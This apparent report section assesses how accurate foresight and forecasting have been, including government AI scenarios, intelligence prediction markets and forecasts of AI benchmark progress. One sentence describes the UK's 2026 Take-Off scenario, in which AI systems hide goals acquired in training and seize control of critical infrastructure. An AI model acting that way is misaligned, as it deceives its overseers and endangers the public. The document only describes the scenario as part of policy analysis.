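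The most instructive miss is cloning. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced that they had already cloned Dolly the sheep this way. Yokoo blames a general weakness of the Delphi method, which reports the middle of the group's opinion and can hide the views of the few people who see a breakthrough coming. That is a serious defect in a tool for finding weak signals, which only a few people are likely to notice at first.

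The Japanese figures resemble a positive predictive value, but sensitivity can't be calculated because the panels scored only topics on the lists. Most of those topics are also things that people want and are trying to build. A 70% success rate for such inventions, many of them only partly achieved after decades, is weak evidence of how well the same experts would spot an unwanted side effect.

### Attention follows the news

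The Japanese surveys also show how official interest in AI has risen and fallen. In a Japanese conference paper on how the surveys' AI forecasts have changed, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched nearly 10,000 topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent.

| Survey year | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

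The counts follow the AI booms of the 1980s and the 2010s, with a delay because the organisers choose topics a few years before they publish. The only AI topic in 2005 was a chip that could understand emotions. The 2010 survey had none, two years before neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition. By 2025, the topics included preventing the spread of false information and preparing for AI that surpasses people.

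A keyword search misses topics that describe AI in other words, so the count of zero may exaggerate the gap. Even so, a survey that looks 30 years ahead should be least affected by a temporary loss of interest in a field, but this one was strongly affected. The 44 topics added in 2025 gave no early warning about AI.

The World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report*, which surveys experts and leaders, treated pandemics similarly. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, respondents to the 2015 edition ranked infectious disease second for impact. In the January 2020 edition it ranked only tenth for impact and was not in the top ten for likelihood. It rose to first for impact in 2021.

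One pandemic cannot prove that omission wrong, although the omission looks foolish in hindsight. A pandemic with a 2% chance of starting in any given year would have an 18% chance of starting within ten years, and could reasonably rank below extreme weather. Still, the ranking was a poor guide to preparation, and the virus was already spreading in Wuhan when the ranking came out.

The US National Intelligence Council did better on substance. Its *Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008, described a possible pandemic caused by a new and highly transmissible respiratory illness. The council thought the disease would probably emerge where many people lived close to animals, as in parts of China and Southeast Asia, and named the SARS coronavirus as one candidate. The warning came 11 years before covid, but the council gave no probability, and one accurate passage in a long report is not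 enough to calculate a hit rate. That would require a list of all the developments described in each edition of *Global Trends*, including those that did not happen.

### Five British futures for AI

The British government's AI scenarios offer a more direct test because they can now be compared with three years of events. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, developed them in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. The office published an early version in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023. Its full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

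The team consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that would strongly affect the future of AI and that nobody could predict with confidence. These were how capable AI would become, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and whether countries would cooperate.

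The team described two plausible extremes in 2030 for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, which need not be the five most likely. The office scored the results from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

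| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The office left out largely benign futures. It assumed no new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies in each future. It also acknowledged that it had done the work quickly and that the work might soon be dated.

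### How the 2023 set looks in late 2026

The scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early for a final verdict, but several statements in the report are specific enough to compare with events so far. Much of the evidence comes from the Government Office for Science's own update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

| Statement in the 2023 set | Position by late 2026 | Value as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A few large companies will probably dominate frontier AI for the next few years | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leaders named in 2023, still make the strongest public models | Right, but already true when written |
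| Highly capable open-source systems could emerge | DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply trained model in January 2025, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leaders | It happened, but "could" would also have fitted if it had not |
| AI progress is slower than many expected and investors are disappointed (AI Disappoints) | AI often completes software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 | Wrong so far |
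| Capable narrow systems start to disrupt the workforce (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | General-purpose models have transformed software development | Partly right about the effect, wrong about the kind of system |
| Highly general systems rapidly become part of the economy and daily life (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025 | Close |

AI Disappoints has fared worst. The 2026 update cites estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time. That length rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The office points out that the figure applies to well-defined software tasks and exaggerates what AI can do in messier work, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

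Knife's Edge is the closest match, but it has one important error. It gives access a score of 1, with a few companies in control. The opposite case, Unpredictable Advanced AI, has powerful open models but little use of them. In reality, a few companies lead, but anyone can download a model that is not far behind. None of the 2023 scenarios had an access score between 1 and 5, so an official who tested a policy against all five scenarios would not have tested it against the present level of access.

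The most confident prediction, that large companies would dominate, was a forecast of no change. Such forecasts are often right, but they give no warning. The interesting statements mostly appeared in scenarios without assigned probabilities. The office also wrote that the real future would probably contain elements of all five scenarios. This makes the set as a whole almost impossible to prove wrong, since AI Disappoints covers slow progress and the other scenarios cover everything faster.

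### What the 2026 revision changed

The office published the new set on 15 June 2026, less than 14 months after the old one became public and with more than three years left before 2030. It reviewed the five uncertainties and decided that they still captured the main ones, but added labour displacement as a sixth after reviewers pointed out that how much people use AI is different from how it affects jobs. The office also rewrote all the supporting evidence and scenarios.

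The largest change is in what counts as slow progress. In the old slow scenario, AI had improved only "somewhat" since the early 2020s. A capability score of 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. In the new slow scenario, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in fields where people can check the answers. Progress slows only after 2028, both in Slow Burn and in Open Frontier, a scenario in which cheaper open-weight models catch up and misuse spreads.

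The other three scenarios assume that progress continues or accelerates. Augmented Growth has new themes as well as new text. In it, the economy booms, people keep control of most tasks and allied countries agree on safety standards. The office had deliberately excluded such a future in 2023, but added this one to balance the risks with opportunities. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of office workers, and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029, and some systems hide goals they acquired in training and gain control of critical infrastructure.

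China also has a much larger role in the new set. Three of the five scenario summaries discuss its position in AI, while the executive summary of the 2023 set does not mention the country.

These revisions are sensible, and updating a view after three years is better than leaving an old report unrevised. The bottom of the office's range moved up sharply, which suggests that the 2023 set placed too much emphasis on slow progress. If the experts had put a probability on each level of capability in 2023, the office could now say how wrong they had been, and whether those who expected faster progress deserved more weight the second time.

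### Scenes from Canada in 2035

In February 2026, Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, published *Foresight on AI*, which turns 20 insights from earlier work into four scenarios illustrated with comics, invented documents and short stories. In one scene, a father asks an AI assistant to find a pizza coupon and learns that it has traded his biometric data for it. In another, a woman cannot rent a flat because landlords' software has marked her down for frequent night-time visitors and undeclared tenants. The visitor may be her brother, who often looks after her son while she works nights.

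Like its British counterpart, the unit says its scenarios are not predictions. It gives no probabilities, and some of the scenes are hard to imagine as forecasts, but others come surprisingly close. One is a letter dated 14 January 2035, informing a customer that an insurer has settled a class action over premiums set with faulty AI and improperly collected personal data. A forecaster could estimate the probability that a Canadian court will approve such a settlement before 2036.

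An official who reads the story about the rejected tenant can see who gets hurt, what information the landlord's system used, and why the woman has no way to correct it. These details could suggest a rule about disclosure or appeals, whereas a forecast that "AI will cause housing discrimination, 80%" would not. But the story doesn't show how common the problem will be, so the official can't tell from it whether the problem deserves more attention than the pizza coupon.

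### Whether to score foresight

People who write scenarios have good reasons to resist scoring them as predictions. The British office considers the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work. It argues that some uncertainty cannot be calculated, because people do not know even the range of possible outcomes, but that officials can still ask whether a plan would work in several different futures.

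A detailed scenario is also almost certain to be wrong as a whole. If each of the six uncertainties had an independent 50% chance of turning out as a scenario described, the chance of all six doing so would be about 1.6%. Scoring five such scenarios as predictions would make even excellent work look bad. Adding probabilities could mislead readers too, because a minister who sees 60% beside one scenario may ignore the other four, including the one that would do the most damage.

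Critics reply that nobody can show that foresight work gives warning unless someone scores it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, has long complained that vague forecasts let experts avoid learning from their mistakes. The objection applies even to scenarios, because the people who write them judge what is likely, whether or not they publish those judgements. The British team removed 19 of its 32 combinations partly because they seemed implausible. Its 2026 key findings also include ordinary predictions, for example that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few firms will continue to dominate.

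Calls for action also depend on likelihood. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI, followed a one-day exercise held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It recommended that governments immediately address the most challenging AI security scenarios, partly because of their "increasing plausibility" and potentially short timelines. When plausibility is a reason to spend public money, it is fair to ask how plausible the scenarios are and to check the answer later.

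The OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists ten risks, from cyberattacks to growing inequality, but gives no probabilities for them. It also sets out ten policy priorities and calls for governments to invest more in AI foresight. A finance ministry deciding which risks to prioritise, or whether to fund more foresight, would reasonably want to know how accurate similar lists have been.

On balance, the critics are right about the parts of foresight that make claims about likelihood, and the practitioners are right about the stories. The two could easily be kept apart without changing the stories. The 2026 British set already groups its scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. With clear resolution criteria, the office could give these probabilities of, say, 30%, 50% and 20%. If progress continued, its Brier score averaged over the three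 (lower is better) would be 0.127, compared with 0.222 for giving each a third. If progress slowed, the office would score 0.26, worse than the even guess. One such result would prove little, but 50 questions about adoption, jobs and misuse would begin to form a record.

Some foresight teams have started to combine scenarios with forecasts. According to the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, its foresight unit runs collective forecasting exercises alongside its scenarios to help governments judge how probable different changes are.

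A scorer can also test scenarios without using probabilities. Their makers want to stretch officials' thinking, so the scorer can check whether the range was wide enough to include what happened. On that test, the 2023 British set did well on capability and poorly on access. The scorer could also check whether events had come to resemble any of the combinations that the team rejected as implausible.

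### Evidence that anyone decided differently

If foresight is meant to improve decisions, its defenders should be able to name some that it improved. The British office says that departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely to test policies and that demand is regular. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, but neither the foreword nor the introduction to the 2026 set identifies a policy that changed because of them.

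Research on whether foresight influences policy relies mostly on participants' accounts and other qualitative evidence. An EU review, *Mutual learning exercise Foresight State of Play*, notes that its information on the impact of foresight comes from self-assessments and qualitative reviews, not full scientific evaluations. For *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2010) surveyed and interviewed experts who had taken part in five exercises in Japan between 1996 and 2007. Such experts can say whether anyone seemed to listen, but they are less able to say what the government would have done without them. Most people also like to think that a project they gave time to mattered, which may bias their answers.

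Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Before a scenario workshop, a policy team could write down its preferred option, its budget and the risks it plans to monitor. It could do this again a month later and record the reason for any change. If several teams were waiting for a workshop, the office could randomly choose which went first and compare their plans with those of the teams still waiting. That would show whether the scenarios changed decisions, though it would take years to learn whether the new decisions were better.

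## Direct comparisons of written assessments with structured forecasts

Foresight teams rarely attach probabilities to their scenarios, so nobody can test the scenarios directly against forecasts. Intelligence reports are easier to test this way. Like horizon scans, they describe in prose what might happen and how worried the reader should be, but they often cover events that will or won't happen within about a year. Researchers have compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market run inside the country's intelligence agencies.

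### From a vague sentence to a scorable question

The market operated on a classified network from 2010 to 2020, and its traders used points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, drew 99 questions from 41 reports, each of which gave the agreed view of specialists from several agencies. They explain their procedure with an invented passage about Country X:

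1. The researchers looked for a passage that implied a forecast. In the example, analysts have "moderate confidence" that the danger of large-scale violence inside Country X will grow over the coming year. They can't rule out that elements of Group 1 will confront Group 2's militia, which could lead to widespread fighting.
2. They chose an event that someone could observe, in this case a lethal confrontation between the two groups before 1 January 2014.
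3. They defined the terms. "Lethal" means at least 100 deaths within one week, with at least ten on each side, and the rules also explain who belongs to each group.
4. They decided what would count as evidence, such as confirmation by a major news source.
5. They sent the question to the organisation that had produced the report, whose reviewers could edit it, and the administrators then posted it on the market.

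The researchers kept 28 of the questions closer to the original language, such as whether elements of Group 1 would "seek to confront" the militia. The market's administrators decided the outcomes of those questions.

Turning a written assessment into a forecasting question adds details that the analysts never wrote. Suppose the question sets a threshold of 100 deaths, and fighting in Country X kills 60 people. The analysts would have been right about the growing risk of violence, but the answer to the question would be no. Anyone scoring the report also has to guess how likely the analysts thought 100 deaths were, since they gave no probability.

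Five experienced analysts inferred probabilities from the reports. They had not taken part in the market and knew less about the subjects than the reports' authors did. For each question, a reader first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The reader then adjusted that estimate for events since publication and gave a new personal forecast. Most questions had only two or three readers, and 16 had just one.

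### A lead for the market

The market's probabilities for what actually happened averaged about 70%, compared with about 58% for the probabilities readers inferred from the reports. The average errors, measured as the distance between the probability and the outcome, were 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports.

The traders had the advantage of newer information, because questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the relevant report was published. Stastny and Lehner give two reasons to doubt that this explains the market's lead. The lead was smaller for questions with longer delays, and when the readers adjusted their inferences for recent events, the average error fell only to 0.394.

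The probabilities from both sources were too high. Four of the 15 events that the market put at around 70% occurred, as did eight of the 24 that the readers thought the reports put at that level. Stastny and Lehner had no clear explanation for this, but suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

### Mandel's reply

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data and argued that the study had in effect compared the market with the five people who read the reports, rather than with the reports themselves. These readers had written down their own opinions just before inferring what each report implied, and people find it hard to put a recent opinion aside. Mandel notes that even judges cannot fully disregard inadmissible evidence when they know they should.

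The correlation between the readers' own forecasts and those they inferred from the reports was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Readers who forecast well themselves also tended to infer more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between average accuracy on the two tasks across the five readers. The best reader had an average Brier score (the squared error, so lower is better) of 0.145 and the worst 0.362. They did not all answer the same questions, so some of that range may reflect differences in difficulty, but the measured accuracy of a report clearly depended on who read it.

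Mandel also calculated average Brier scores for all the forecasts:

| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers were analysts working alone, yet their first forecasts were about as accurate as the market's crowd forecasts and significantly more accurate than the probabilities they inferred. The inferred probabilities did no better than answering 50% to every question, which would score 0.25.

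The last row favors the reports over the market, but it may contain an error. Brier scores for yes-or-no questions lie between 0 and 1, so scores that average 0.150 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.357. To reach the 0.355 in Mandel's table, the readers would have had to put almost every final forecast at or very near 0% or 100%, which is implausible for experienced analysts. Even if the figures are correct, the advantage over the market was not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

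Mandel also objects that even if the market were more accurate, this would not show that pooling opinions was the reason. Reports pool opinions too, through review by peers and managers, and other differences could explain the gap. Traders choose which questions to answer and when, and they learn how accurate they were. Analysts usually work on topics chosen by others, to a policymaker's timetable, and are much more accountable for mistakes.

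### How much misreading would matter

The two researchers replied that a high correlation between readers' inferences and their own forecasts does not prove bias. Someone who predicts Toronto's average temperature for each month and then copies a weather website's forecasts will produce two similar lists, because everyone knows that July is warmer than January. So they also compared each reader's inferences with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced those inferences. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both sets of numbers came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that readers' own opinions explain about 12% of the variation in their inferences.

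That is a good answer to the objection that readers just repeated their own opinions, but random misreading would also make the reports look less accurate than they were. If readers misjudge the intended probabilities at random, the average Brier score rises by the square of the typical error. The gap between the reports and the market is 0.064, so a typical error of about 25 percentage points would account for all of it.

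Errors of that size are plausible. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' inferences were at least 50 points apart. If each reader made independent, normally distributed errors of 25 points, about 23 questions would be expected to have gaps that large. This rough calculation ignores the limits at 0% and 100%, and it doesn't measure how accurate the authors' own beliefs were. Still, unclear writing could explain the result even if the authors didn't lack foresight.

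Stastny and Lehner would not regard this as a flaw, because they set out to measure reports as readers understand them and don't assume that the report writers had an exact probability in mind. Their method is a reasonable test of what a minister takes away from a report. People tend to use the result to judge whether analysts or traders are better at predicting the future, but the study is a poor test of that and supports neither side.

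Mandel proposes a cleaner trial in which researchers would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way. Some analysts would state probabilities using the agencies' seven approved phrases, which the researchers would convert to numbers, and others would give numbers directly.

The market can no longer be used for such a trial because its funding expired in 2020. It had collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one interviewee's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The study interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the market was so little used. Sixty per cent of the answers mentioned bureaucratic politics, 56% a lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% not knowing how accurate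 such forecasts could be. Samotin and colleagues treat the market's superior accuracy as established, citing the 2018 study but not Mandel's reply.

### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

A better-known claim is that superforecasters without access to secrets were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access. It goes back at least to 1 November 2013, when *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius attributed a figure of about 30% to a participant in a forecasting project. IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, was then running a four-year forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it.

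People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with the analysts' prediction market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. But fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the finished study cannot have been the source. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say they don't know what Ignatius saw.

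The study did not test superforecasters by themselves. The winning forecasts came from a formula that combined the forecasts of a mixed pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The formula used each person's most recent forecast, gave more weight to people with good records and test results, and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%.

The project used this formula for the last step, with p as the combined probability and a as a number chosen from past results:

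adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1.5, a probability of 70% becomes 78%. This adjustment helps when a group is too cautious, as it often is when each member knows only part of the evidence. It improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.05 if the event happens and worsens it from 0.49 to 0.61 if it does not. It improves the average score if events that the group puts at 70% happen more than about 74% of the time.

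The analysts' forecasts did not get this treatment. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, notes that the Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market. It performed about as well as the analysts' market, so the outsiders had little or no advantage when both groups used the same kind of system. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The reviewers conclude that the method of combining forecasts probably explains part of the 34.7%, but that nobody knows how analysts would have done with the project's method.

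Results from the tournament's final year help show how large that part might be. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared markets with weighted polls on 136 questions. The polls were 6% more accurate among ordinary forecasters and 10% more accurate among superforecasters, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters improved accuracy by 20% in the markets and 23% in the polls, even though the ordinary crowds were about three times as large.

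A poll of superforecasters had 27% less error than an ordinary market, and the two differed in both method and people. The method alone therefore probably accounts for only a modest share of Goldstein's 34.7%. Most of the rest may come from including proven forecasters and giving them more weight. The Good Judgment Project picked out the top 2% of its forecasters each year. Nobody had done this for the analysts' market, which was open to thousands of people.

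Good Judgment has one piece of indirect evidence for the original claim. In the final year, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the weighted formula, which had beaten the analysts' market the year before. But the questions were different, and finding no significant difference does not show that the two methods were equally good. Atanasov and colleagues still cite Goldstein's study as showing that superforecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

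A weighted crowd without secret information outperformed a market of analysts with access to it by about a third. This doesn't show that the average superforecaster knows more about Yemen than a Yemen specialist, partly because analysts could trade on subjects far from their own. The Arb reviewers found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage in it was about 3%.

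### Canadian analysts who used numbers

Some analysts do write down probabilities, so scorers don't have to guess them. For about six years, a division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat put numbers on its forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, using a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of its reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts, against what happened.

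The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. They would have scored worse, at 0.240, if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that occurred. In 94% of the forecasts, their probability was on the correct side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Events they considered likely happened more often than they expected, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes tried the formula that the Good Judgment Project used to make its forecasts more extreme. With the formula's parameter *a* set to 2.2, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But they chose that value using the same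 forecasts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

Excluding vague forecasts could have made these results look better than they should. Mandel and Barnes left out about 16% of the unconditional forecasts because the analysts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. Among the forecasts with numbers, about 20% had outcomes too unclear to score. Treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the Brier score to 0.097, and giving partial credit for unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090, but both scores are still good.

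The Canadian analysts answered different and possibly easier questions than the American market, so their better score than its 0.188 doesn't show that they are much better forecasters. For example, the analysts gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Governments rarely start wars in any given half-year, so a low probability is usually a safe answer. No outside forecasters answered the Canadian questions, so the study shows that analysts can be accurate and that agencies can track their accuracy, but not whether a market would have done better.

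The analysts were also accurate when they expressed probabilities in words. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined another 3,622 forecasts and converted verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers for the 2,013 they could code. These forecasts were again underconfident. Horizon scanners who dislike percentages could therefore use a fixed set of phrases and still have their forecasts scored, as long as they specify the event each phrase refers to.

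### Finding questions and answering them

In all of these studies, the forecasters answered questions that someone else had thought of. The American traders did not have to notice trouble in Country X, because an analyst had already written about it and a researcher had turned the passage into a question. IARPA's tournament also gave its forecasters their questions. A horizon scan is supposed to find subjects before anyone is asking about them.

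A Brier score can't measure how well a scan detects emerging risks, because it covers only the questions forecasters were asked. Suppose a scan lists ten AI risks but misses an eleventh that causes most of the damage. Forecasters who give accurate probabilities for the ten will get an excellent score even though nobody was warned about the eleventh.

Some intelligence officials think finding the right subjects matters more than predicting outcomes. Thomas Fingar, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, has written that prediction should not be the goal of strategic analysis, according to *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015).

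The American study offers slight evidence that written analysis is useful even when its forecasts are poor. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast away from the one the report implied. One reader, for example, began at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. The change improved the forecast in 32 of these cases. Stastny and Lehner suggest that the readers had learned from the report's account of what was driving events but rejected its conclusion. These cases are a small part of the data, and across all the forecasts, reading the reports did not significantly improve accuracy.

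Forecasters could also look for questions themselves. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed wanted analysts to write some of the market's questions. Others wanted to take the questions from the National Security Strategy or from requests by the National Security Council. That would probably make busy officials more interested in the answers, but it would limit the market to problems the government already recognises.

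None of these studies scored a horizon scan against forecasters, and technicalities and colleagues mention no such trial in their review. Researchers could run one in two stages. First, a scanning panel and a group of forecasters would search separately for emerging risks and submit lists of the same length. Independent editors would then turn each item into a question with a deadline and resolution criteria, without revealing who had suggested it, and both groups would give a probability for every question.

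After the deadline, Brier scores would show which group was better at judging likelihood. To find out which had searched better, the organisers would ask outsiders who had seen neither list to compile the harms that had occurred, then count how many each group had named. The panel might find more of the real risks while the forecasters gave better probabilities, in which case a government would have good reason to pay for both.

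## How structured forecasts about AI have turned out

Some probability forecasts about AI have now passed their deadlines. The results show how well people judge the speed and consequences of a technology they are already watching but, as with the intelligence questions, they can't show who would have noticed a risk first. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while forecasts of its effects on the world erred in both directions.

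### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, who had earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions like those in the disputed comparison with intelligence analysts. Others were experts in one of the tournament's subjects. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, partly to find out whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

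By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute described the scores in a post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
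| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but even they gave the actual outcomes only about a 25% chance on average. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

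The forecasters overestimated progress in clean energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and clean energy, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for clean energy. Their better AI scores may reflect optimism about their own fields as much as any special insight.

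Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters were still no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it was still no more accurate than the rule that current trends would continue.

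This result weakens the case for paying for a panel, because extending a trend costs almost nothing. But a trend line needs past measurements, and none exist for a harm that nobody has seen yet.

The institute also examined whether short-run accuracy indicated whose views on long-term risks to trust. It found no sign of this. Forecasters with excellent scores on the 38 questions were no more likely than those with poor scores to rate the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 as high or low. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%.

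### One year ahead

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results.

Most respondents came through the site's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People with these views would be expected to overestimate AI more than most people.

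| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
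| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly because it combined early guesses that were too low with later ones that were somewhat too high. On 20 December 2024, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of about 24%, which was already higher than the median forecast up to that point for the end of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

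The largest forecasting error among the benchmarks was on Cybench. Some respondents thought the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting score, because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model, ten points above the figure they supplied. Cybench scores, which are based on competition puzzles, are also an imperfect guide to how much criminals will use AI to break into real systems.

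Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 81% of the ranges pooled across the five benchmarks contained it, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling, but growth sped up and revenue rose about 4.8-fold.

### A forecast about a risk rating

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were before it added safeguards. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the rating for autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without people) would do the same. Both ratings rose to medium. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, but Epoch AI counts this as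 having happened too.

That last result depends on a judgement about the resolution criteria. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would have to mark the question as ambiguous. Epoch AI counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, seemed to meet the old definition of high risk. A model met that definition if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create such a threat. A question about persuasion went unresolved because OpenAI dropped the category. A company's rating covers what its model could do and doesn't measure whether anyone has used the model to hurt people.

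### Virology on a test and in a laboratory

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI model had matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments.

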